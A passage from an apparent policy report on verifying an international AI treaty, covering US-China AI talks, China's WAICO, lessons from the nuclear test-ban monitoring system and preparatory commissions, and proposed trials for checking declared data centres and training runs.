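2. Proof-based verification would have the developer supply technical evidence for a claim, perhaps a cryptographic record that others can check without seeing the model.
3. Infrastructure-based verification would draw on the chips, cables and power supply.

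Rivals would probably want all three methods, because oversight could start soonest, good proofs would reveal the least, and monitoring the infrastructure would depend least on the developer's honesty.

Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing, and contact with authorities and companies. They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. This may be the most useful part for now, because Beijing won't accept a sensor that only Americans have tested. Some of the same researchers had reached a similar view earlier in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the safer subjects for joint work.

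### Where official contact stands

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls them a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

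On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This was the clearest sign that the talks might involve the institutes' work. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, had argued that sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities could be among the most valuable results of such contact.

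Institutes could also help run the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Technical staff at existing safety institutes or new regulators could run the channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives, who would also review incidents afterwards. Joint reviews would be good practice for inspectors, since both sides would have to examine the same evidence and agree on what happened.

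Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. Trump, who had previously argued that rules would help China win, then announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. It is unclear whether officials held a formal session of the dialogue that month. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

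None of this includes a limit on training or a right to inspect. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States and China are roughly where Brazil and Argentina were in 1985, when the Brazilian and Argentine presidents had set up a working group but hadn't yet seen each other's nuclear plants. If an American and a Chinese testing laboratory exchanged visits and used only open-weight models, the two countries would move closer to the stage Brazil and Argentina had reached by 1987, without revealing much.

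### China's institutes and its new organisation

CAISI would first need a Chinese partner, and China has no single institute like Britain's. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign institutes. They included Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents China abroad, while its members do their own research and testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for dangers including hacking, biological risks and deception. It also builds its own models, so under a treaty it might have to judge a competitor.

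A Chinese partner for inspections would need authority over data centres as well as skill at testing models. The government would have to provide much of this, and an American inspector would want to know which ministry could grant access to the data centres.

China has also founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike the Network, it is based on a treaty, which governments signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). By November the number of founding members had grown from 29 to 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

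SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 WAICO members, including Russia, Iran, Indonesia, South Africa and Brazil, but not Argentina. Kenya is the only one that also belongs to the Network. A Council makes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's three priorities are to build AI skills in developing countries, to match suppliers of the technology with countries that want it, and to support the UN. SESEC's account mentions no power to test models or enter data centres.

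WAICO is also still being set up. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date of the Russian decree and the date the agreement takes effect, which may be a mix-up.

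Members held what sounds like a preparatory meeting in Beijing in November, although Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* called it the organisation's first summit. An Iranian official said in IRIB News' *پیشنهاد ایران برای ایجاد دپارتمان اخلاق هوش مصنوعی* that participants had discussed unfinished drafts on the Council, the Secretariat and the finances, and that he hoped the first official summit and Council meeting would follow a month later.

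China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Even if the United States joined, WAICO would be poorly suited to inspecting the two leading powers, since China proposed it and hosts its headquarters. The Network has a similar problem, since the United States is a member and China is not. But a WAICO working group could compare test methods with the Network, and Kenya could introduce them.

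### Starting with two countries or with many

A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China would cover the two countries that matter most and need only their consent. Each would have to show its data centres to one rival instead of dozens of governments, and would have a strong reason to inspect the other's thoroughly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. They also build it around a coalition led by these two countries, and make verification a key part because the parties don't trust each other.

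But two countries can't close the loopholes by themselves, because a company could train a forbidden model in a third country. There, 79,000 chips in one or two data centres would be enough to finish within a year. Bilateral agreements also don't scale well, since ten countries that all wanted to inspect one another would need 45 of them.

Each rival might also ignore what its inspectors found if both secretly wanted to exceed the limit, or if an accusation would wreck a valuable trade deal. Other governments would have no way to tell. The inspections could stop overnight if relations broke down, for example over Taiwan.

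A body that was global from the start would avoid most of these problems and give countries without frontier models a voice. But it would take longer to negotiate, and the United States and China could each stay out. If both did, the body would have very little to inspect.

ABACC is good evidence that a bilateral inspection body and a global one can work together, but weak evidence that the first leads to the second. The four-party agreement came only five months after the bilateral one, and it joined Argentina and Brazil's arrangement to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957 and already had trained staff, laboratories and a Board. An American-Chinese arrangement would have no such body to join.

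The best choice is probably a bilateral arrangement designed to admit more countries later. The two governments could write the accounting rules, data formats and instrument designs so that other countries could adopt them unchanged, and agree to open the arrangement to new members after three years. They could also let a third institute observe from the first visit. Singapore's is a plausible candidate. The observer would play a small part of the IAEA's role, because if the two governments wanted to overlook something, they would have to do so in front of a witness.

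This would be an awkward beginning for the Network. CAISI would be the only member guaranteed a part in the inspections, even though the British institute is much larger.

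## How a group of scientists prepared the nuclear test ban's monitoring system

Governments can prepare to verify a treaty long before they agree to have one. From 1976 to 1996, the Group of Scientific Experts, which included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, designed and tested a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions. The negotiations that produced the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began only in 1994. If the AI safety institutes want to do treaty work before there is a treaty, this group is probably their best model. It succeeded partly because an earlier attempt had failed.

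### The experts' conference of 1958

In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests created pressure for a ban. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets thought the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans wanted them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

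The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes how a single Western team, with members from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and in the sea. Underground explosions were harder, because a deep one releases no radioactive debris and only its seismic waves reach other countries.

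The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called RAINIER in September 1957. American officials first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away, then changed the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded many signals of similar strength that day. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as RAINIER's, so a monitoring system also has to match signals from the same event across different stations.

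The delegations proposed three very different networks:

- The Soviets wanted 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to catch the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. They thought existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests.
- Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to detect and identify 90% of underground events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT).
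- The British suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would do the same for events of five kilotons or more.

The conference recommended a network close to the British one, with 170 to 180 posts according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. This network would have left about a tenth of the five-kiloton events unexplained. The Soviets expected 20 of these a year and the Americans 100. Western experts wanted inspectors to visit the site of every one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The conference ended without settling the disagreement.

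Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report, and talks began that October. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next thirty years, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Nobody built the network, though Richards and Zavales conclude that it would have worked about ten times better than the United States demanded in 1963.

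The experts in Geneva had too little data to know this. They also had to discuss how much uncertainty was acceptable, which is a political question. A conference called today to decide whether states can verify an AI treaty would be in a similar position, because power monitoring has had few real trials.

### A standing group with a narrow task

Experts continued to meet occasionally until 1973. After the last meeting, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*). They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. The main forum for disarmament talks, now called the Conference on Disarmament, created one in Geneva on 22 July 1976.

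Governments chose the members. Console's list of participants shows that the Soviet Union missed the first session, in August 1976, and that Romania was the only Soviet-bloc country to attend. Within a year, the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany and several others had joined. China was taking part by 1986.

The Group's leaders came from Sweden and Norway. It had only two chairmen in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, and one scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal. Five study groups did much of the detailed work, and in the mid-1980s three of them had one leader from each bloc. A Canadian and an East German ran the group on stations. The Group adopted its reports by consensus. But it put national research results in appendices that the other members didn't have to endorse, so one country's disputed findings couldn't hold up a whole report.

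The Group's task was to specify an international monitoring system, and for political reasons it could consider only seismology. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* (Dahlman, 2013) stresses that governments saw the Group's work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a commitment to start them. Even so, in March 1986 the Group told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that some delegations wanted to tie its work to progress on a treaty, while others thought this was not a matter for the scientists. The Group recorded both views and went on with its next test.

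By March 1978 the group had a basic design for the system. More than 50 stations around the world would send data to international centres over the telecommunications network that weather services used. Stations would routinely send Level I data, which was a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. They would send Level II data, which was mainly the full recording, only on request. Since Level I messages were short enough for telex, countries could have started with the equipment they had.

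### How a station locates an explosion

The measurements are simple enough for every country to check. An explosion or earthquake sends out several kinds of wave, and the fastest arrives first. Suppose that the fast wave travels at 8 km a second and a slower one at 3.5 km a second. If they reach a station 80 seconds apart, the distance is

80 ÷ (1/3.5 − 1/8) ≈ 498 km.

The direction comes from an array, a group of seismometers that each detect the wave at a slightly different moment. A 3-degree error in direction would move the estimated position by about 26 km at that distance.

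Much of the progress came from national laboratories such as NORSAR, a Norwegian institute. The United States paid it to run a huge array of seismometers because Norway was a good place to record Soviet tests. After the Americans decided in 1976 to reduce the array, NORSAR's scientists tried a much smaller one, with six seismometers in an area 2 km across. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* reports that the small array's location estimates were typically within 30 km of those from the whole Nordic network. In 1985 NORSAR invited the Conference on Disarmament to see an improved version, and 84 people from 41 countries came. Other countries later built similar arrays.

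### Three tests

The Group tried out its design in many small trials and three large ones.

| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of main test | Two months | 42 days | Five years |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 50 to 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Level I only | Levels I and II | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
| International centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

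The 1984 test mainly checked whether the messages would get through. National centres sent their measurements over the weather network, and the three international centres sent back lists of the events they had found. Some stations still sent their recordings to the national centre by post. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) notes that the stations were very unevenly spread because their locations depended on which countries volunteered. Parts of the weather network therefore went untested. The parts that countries used generally delivered the data intact.

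The 1991 test was much more ambitious, and more went wrong. The Group's preliminary report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) lists the main problems:

- About 20% of the 65,000 signals that countries reported arrived after the deadline.
- The centres couldn't match more than half of the signals to any event.
- The final lists were due within seven days but generally came a day or two late, and a few came more than two weeks late.
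- The four centres often disagreed. All four reported only about 40% of the events on the final lists.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the system picked up many European quarry blasts but had poor coverage of Africa and South America.

Some of these faults had simple causes. Many of the unmatched signals were weak local ones that only one station had detected. But the disagreement between the centres was serious, because a government accused of a secret test could have cited whichever centre's list left out the event.

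In its new design, the Group divided the stations into about 50 primary ones, which would send their recordings continuously, and about 100 auxiliary ones, which would send them on request. It also replaced the four centres with one, so there was only one list. The new centre was in Arlington, Virginia, which Moscow might have found hard to accept ten years earlier. Scientists from many other countries helped to develop and run it.

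The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995. More than 50 countries took part according to Console, or 60 according to Dahlman. The prototype centre listed 99,212 events before it closed in early 2000, or about 50 a day. Nearly all of these must have been earthquakes and ordinary blasts, which let the Group test its system every day without anyone setting off a nuclear weapon.

### From the prototype to the treaty

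Governments negotiated the treaty while this test was being prepared and carried out. Some of the Group's scientists advised the negotiators, who adopted much of the Group's design. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, slightly more than the Group had planned. The negotiators also added three kinds of station that the Group's mandate had excluded, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Including 16 radionuclide laboratories, the system has 337 facilities. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the Group's work.

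Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the treaty was still not in force.

The prototype centre kept running while a new organisation in Vienna built the permanent one, and the prototype centre handed over its software in stages until early 2002. Many of the Group's members moved to Vienna to join the organisation's staff or continued as national delegates. An AI testing body could save years in the same way if its first inspectors had already worked with the instruments and data formats.

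### The centre supplies data and states judge it

The treaty divides the work into four steps:

1. Stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
2. The centre works out which signals belong together and lists each event's time, place, depth and strength. It adds figures that help to screen out natural earthquakes.
3. National data centres study the lists and the recordings, along with anything else their governments know, for example from satellites.
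4. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the IAEA, whose own staff assess compliance. A government that suspects a violation of the test ban treaty can use the treaty's consultation and clarification process, which NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes as part of the verification system.

This arrangement avoided much of the 1958 quarrel over who should judge an unexplained event. The Group concentrated on giving all governments the same data and left them to tell explosions from earthquakes. Its full name included the words "detect and identify seismic events", but after fifteen years it hadn't yet addressed how to make that distinction.

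The disadvantage is that each government needs its own experts. NORSAR is Norway's national data centre and gives the foreign ministry assessments that the staff in Vienna have no mandate to provide. Yet the ministry cut NORSAR's funding for many years, and the annual amount has only recently returned to its 1999 level. A country without such an institute has to trust another country's assessment or go without an assessment.

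An AI safety institute could do the same job as NORSAR, receiving the treaty body's data on large data centres, analysing them and advising its own government. It wouldn't have to be neutral, because a rival's institute would have the same data and could challenge its conclusions. Even CAISI could do this work without giving up its duty to American interests.

The weak point is data sharing. Earthquake recordings contain few secrets, but detailed power readings could reveal how a company trains its models. The treaty body might have to give governments only summaries, which they would have to trust its staff to prepare honestly. States could reduce that problem by letting a few experts from each side examine the full readings at the site.

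### How the Network compares with the Group

The Group reported to the Conference on Disarmament, which made it easier for governments to send experts and pay for new stations. The Network lacks these advantages because it reports to no negotiating body. But the Conference didn't negotiate a test ban for most of the time the Group existed, which suggests that an AI group could start work before treaty negotiations begin. It would still need a formal mandate and someone to report to, and the American-Chinese dialogue on AI could provide both.

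Two proposals would repeat the Group's work for nuclear disarmament. Dahlman wanted a network of scientists, open to every country, that could start preparing without a political forum. But he warned that occasional meetings and publications wouldn't achieve much by themselves. Brazil and Norway have proposed an expert group on verifying disarmament that would work within the UN, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. This group would develop approaches to verification without designing the system for a particular treaty.

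The absence of rivals is a bigger problem for the Network. The Group could start without the Soviet Union because its rules let the Soviets join as equals a few months later. China has no such invitation to the Network, and NIST's wish to counter "authoritarian influence" makes one unlikely. Creating a new group with some of the same people would probably be easier than turning the Network into one that China would join.

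The Group also had a much simpler question. Its members wanted to know when, where and how strongly the ground had shaken, whereas the Network's results depend on prompts, tools and budgets. Counting chips and measuring electricity would be closer to the Group's work, but a sensor on a chip's power supply has to be inside the data centre, and only the people there can check it. Seismic waves, however, cross borders, so Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission. Stations in many countries recorded the larger events, which made it hard for one government to falsify the evidence.

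Finally, the Group had twenty years, and with AI the Network may not have that long. Some of the Group's delays came from waiting for better computers and data links, which an AI group already has. But an AI group would have to keep revising its agreed methods as AI chips change, whereas the treaty could still use the Group's main design from 1978 because earthquakes don't change.

### What an AI group could test now

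The simplest trial would be an exchange of declarations. For example, six countries could each choose five data centres whose owners are willing to take part. Every month for half a year, each country would report how many chips its sites have, how much electricity they used and which large computing jobs they ran. Two experimental centres, one in the United States and one in China, would separately compile the reports and look for contradictions. Each country would also plant a few errors in its reports, such as an omitted delivery of chips, and give the organisers a sealed list of them.

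The organisers could then count how many reports came late, how often the two centres disagreed and how many planted errors they found. The organisers should expect poor results at first, because the seismologists had spent four years preparing for their second test and a fifth of their data still missed the deadline.

The trial should copy the two levels of data. A data centre with 100,000 chips that recorded each chip's power use once a second, at four bytes a reading, would produce

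100,000 × 4 × 86,400 ≈ 35 billion bytes a day,

or 35 gigabytes. Console says that the test ban's whole system now handles about 36. So a site should send a short summary routinely, keep the full readings, and hand over a particular day's if a centre asks for them.

A joint check of a working data centre would be harder to arrange, but it has a nuclear precedent. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. For AI, the Lowy Institute suggests that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which data-centre operators would let researchers install verification instruments and study the results. It also points out that engineers could design such instruments into new data centres.

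American and Chinese engineers could use these sites to test their sensors side by side. The operator would run ordinary work during 40 one-hour periods and add a disguised training run to 20 of them, chosen at random. Each team would write down which periods it thought included a training run before seeing the other team's answers. A team that tossed a coin for each period would get 30 or more right about once in 900 trials, so a score that high would be good evidence that its sensors worked. If the teams disagreed, they could go through the recordings together to find out why.

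The Network's members could begin by exchanging declarations, using data centres in their own countries and inviting Chinese institutes to observe. They should publish the formats and error rates so that China can run the same trial at home before deciding whether to join.

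## Operating before the treaty is in force: preparatory commissions

The Group of Scientific Experts depended on whatever stations and staff each country chose to lend. That changed after governments began signing the test ban treaty in September 1996. The treaty still isn't in force, but the signatories set up a temporary organisation, called a preparatory commission, to build the monitoring system. An AI treaty could have a preparatory commission within weeks of the first signatures, and the commission could hire testers and inspectors while parliaments were still debating the treaty.

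### How signatories create a commission

A treaty usually takes effect only after enough states have ratified it (formally confirmed that they accept it). Until then, the organisation the treaty describes doesn't exist, so it can't hire anyone, rent an office or buy equipment. The signatories can avoid this problem by passing a resolution that creates a separate, temporary organisation.

For the test ban they did so in New York on 19 November 1996. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), the commission has:

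- the legal standing of an international organisation, with authority to make agreements;
- a yearly budget, which all signatories share according to an adjusted version of the UN's scale;
- a secretariat, which may hire only citizens of signatory states;
- a list of work, including operating manuals, a training programme for inspectors, and trial running of the monitoring stations.

(People often call the commission itself the CTBTO, although the permanent organisation of that name will exist only when the treaty is in force.)

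The members try to decide by consensus. If they can't, the chairman delays the vote by 24 hours, and a two-thirds majority then settles matters of substance. A state that hasn't paid within a year of being billed normally loses its vote. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reports that the members suspended their first session on 22 November because they couldn't agree on a budget, a structure or personnel. The secretariat started work in Vienna the following March.

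A commission prepares to enforce a treaty but doesn't put the treaty's obligations into effect. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. Unless they have agreed otherwise, any of these states can stop applying the treaty by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join.

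Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013. It joined on 14 September, and the treaty was due to take effect for Syria a month later. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, almost two weeks before that date. But provisional application is easy to end. Iran began applying its Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, and inspectors lost the wider access the protocol had given them.

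Signing a treaty creates a weaker duty: to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban commission, says in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) that all 188 signatories have therefore agreed not to test. This commitment may discourage testing, but it doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a signatory's territory.

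### Three commissions compared

| | IAEA | Chemical weapons | Test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's life | October 1956 to October 1957 | February 1993 to May 1997 | Since November 1996 |
| Ratifications needed | 18, including three of five named states | Any 65 | All of 44 named states |
| Main work | Plans for the first budget, staff and headquarters | Training inspectors, writing manuals, testing laboratories | Building and running a monitoring system, training inspectors |
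| Outcome | Agency opened within a year | First inspections in June 1997 | Treaty still not in force |

The IAEA's preparatory commission had the easiest job because it didn't need to have inspectors ready on the first day. The Chemical Weapons Convention's commission needed inspectors ready by then, since states had to declare their weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect. It left some disputes for the permanent organisation to settle, but its inspectors were at work within weeks.

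How long the commissions last has depended more on the treaties' rules for entry into force than on the difficulty of the work. The chemical commission waited until October 1996 for the 65th ratification, from Hungary, and then another 180 days, as the treaty required. The test-ban commission had most of its stations running by 2009, but its treaty has still not entered into force.

### Why 44 states must ratify the test ban

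The negotiators wanted the ban to take effect only when it covered every country that might build a bomb. They listed 44 states that had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026) describes them as states that possessed nuclear technology at the time. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel without calling them nuclear powers. India announced before the text was final that it wouldn't sign, but the negotiators kept it on the list.

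The test ban treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In total, 179 states have ratified, the latest being Tonga in July, as Persico (2026) reported in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*.

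A long list of required states is risky even if each is very likely to join. If every one of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would do so is

0.95^44 ≈ 10%.

Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). None of the three would then have to go first, but the treaty would still need ratification by the other six states.

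Under the chemical treaty's rule, which set entry into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, the test ban would have been in force for most of its existence. The ratification dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), together with Russia's ratification in June 2000, put the 65th ratification in September 2000, so the treaty would have taken effect in March 2001, without the United States or China. Inspectors still couldn't have gone to North Korea, which would not have been a party.

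### What the test-ban commission has achieved

The commission's stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty. CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests* reports that two weeks after the first test in October 2006, a station 7,500 km away in Yellowknife, Canada, found traces of radioactive xenon that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. More than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test in May 2009, when about 75% of the network was operating, but no station found radioactive gas from it.

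In February 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations detected North Korea's third nuclear test, and member states had data before North Korea announced it. Xenon was detected in Japan and Russia, but only after about 55 days, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*. The stations also detected both 2016 tests. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the largest test, in September 2017, which CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* puts at magnitude 6.1.

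By the end of 2025 the commission had 325 staff and had certified 293 of the planned 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories, or 91% of the system. Its 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, the same total as in 2025, and about 80% of its spending goes to verification, according to CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*.

Countries that haven't ratified also contribute. The commission certified a Chinese station in 2025. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, weeks after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends data to Vienna, as Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

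But a temporary organisation that lasts thirty years has to replace its equipment before the treaty is in force. The EU (2026) warned in May that the frozen budget threatened the stations' upkeep, and urged states to pay what they owed. At the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from about 95% a year earlier.

The biggest gap is on-site inspection. Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request a search of up to 1,000 square km, which will need the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members. Until then, nobody can request one. This matters because the stations can reliably detect explosions of 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere in the world, but not much smaller ones. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests. Both deny it, and the commission can't send inspectors to check.

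Until the treaty is in force, its preparatory commission can only practise inspections. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts with 150 tonnes of equipment took part in a mock inspection in Namibia, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, gives the cost as N$150 million, roughly US$9 million, and the search area as about 900 square km. The organisers planted evidence but used no nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another played the inspected state, and others represented the governments that had asked for the search. This was only the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Sri Lanka had been due to host it but pulled out in 2025.

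### What an AI commission could do at once

| Subject | Before the treaty is in force | Only once it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Recruit and train them, and run trial inspections at volunteers' data centres | Enter a site under the treaty's inspection rights |
| Laboratories | Test the institutes and approve them provisionally | Use their results to stop a release |
| Manuals | Write them and try them out | Apply them as treaty rules |
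| Declarations | Collect voluntary ones and improve the forms | Require complete ones |
| Instruments | Check them and install them by agreement | Install them in every declared data centre |
| Violations | Draft the procedure | Find a state in non-compliance |

The work in the left-hand column takes several years. The example treaty's inspectors might visit 80 large data centres every month, in teams of three that spend two days at each. That makes 5,760 inspector-days a year. If each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, the treaty body would need about 58 inspectors. Finding that many qualified people would be hard once the treaty was in force.

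Trained people also leave. If 15% go each year, the commission would have to train about nine new inspectors a year to keep its numbers up. Without replacements, fewer than half would remain after five years. The test-ban commission had 96 trainees at the end of 2025 and another 140 people on its list, whom it keeps prepared with refresher courses.

A trial inspection for AI could follow the Namibian pattern. One team would hide a training run in a rented data centre, another would search for it, and a third would play a government that delays the inspectors in every way the treaty allows. Renting 5,000 chips for two weeks at $2 an hour each would cost about $3.4 million. The commission should run the trial every year, because AI hardware changes much faster than the methods for finding a nuclear test site.

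Without such preparation, a treaty's first deadlines could arrive before anyone was ready to check compliance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal to ban artificial superintelligence, would create its agency through the treaty. States would have 120 days after entry into force to register their larger groups of AI chips and move them into declared sites, where the agency would monitor them continuously. None of the draft's fifteen articles provides for a preparatory commission, so the agency would have to appoint a director, hire staff and acquire instruments in the same 120 days.

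An AI commission would still achieve less before entry into force than the test-ban commission, because its best instruments have to be inside data centres. Without permission to enter them, it could study only satellite images, trade figures and open-weight models, which is far less than a working detection system.

Separate agreements could narrow the gap. The test-ban commission has signed agreements or arrangements with 50 of the 89 states that host its facilities, and 42 of these are in force even though the treaty isn't. An AI commission could similarly make a binding agreement with Britain or Singapore to keep sensors in two or three named data centres.

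The treaty could also use provisional application for its simplest duties. Ratification might take years, and even the 180 days that the chemical treaty added after ratification would give a million chips time to complete six consecutive runs of 10^27 FLOP. The example treaty should therefore oblige signatories to declare their chips and give notice of large runs from the day they sign. Governments would probably accept this more readily than early inspections, though a government that meant to cheat could declare too little.

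### Two entry rules for the example treaty

If the treaty can't enter into force until both the United States and China have ratified it, neither would have to accept a limit that didn't bind the other. Without that assurance, probably neither would join.

Requiring both countries to ratify the treaty risks giving each a veto. In the United States, a treaty normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. If each country had a 50% chance of ratifying and decided independently, there would be a 25% chance that both ratified. If they always made the same decision, the chance would be 50%. The real figure is probably somewhere between, so the commission would more likely than not remain preparatory, as the test-ban commission has, while both countries went on training larger models.

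Now suppose that any 30 states could bring the treaty into force. The 27 members of the European Union could do so with Britain, Canada and Japan. The treaty body would soon be permanent and could inspect data centres in all 30 countries. But the treaty would not bind the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and companies could move their largest training runs to the United States. If those two countries held nine-tenths of the world's advanced AI chips, the inspectors could count at most a tenth. Members might soon ask why they were restraining only themselves, and leave.

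This rule could also cost the organisation money. A commission can bill every signatory, including those that never ratify. On the UN's current scale, the United States and China would owe about 42% of the budget. If the treaty took effect without them, they would owe nothing, and the 30 members would have to cover their share.

The chemical weapons treaty offers some hope that major powers will join once enough other countries have ratified. When Hungary's ratification set the starting date, neither the United States nor Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had ratified. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, partly because the United States would otherwise have had no seat on the Executive Council and no Americans among the inspectors. Russia joined that November. But both countries had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The Treaty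 on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. So far, the United States and China look more like those nuclear-armed states in their approach to AI.

The best solution is probably to start the treaty in two stages. Ratification by any 30 states would create the permanent organisation and give it inspection rights in those states. The limits on training and release would begin only when the United States and China had both ratified. Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons worked in a similar way. It was meant to start once every state in the region had joined and certain other conditions were met, but each state could waive those conditions for itself. By 1969, enough states had done so to set up the treaty's agency.

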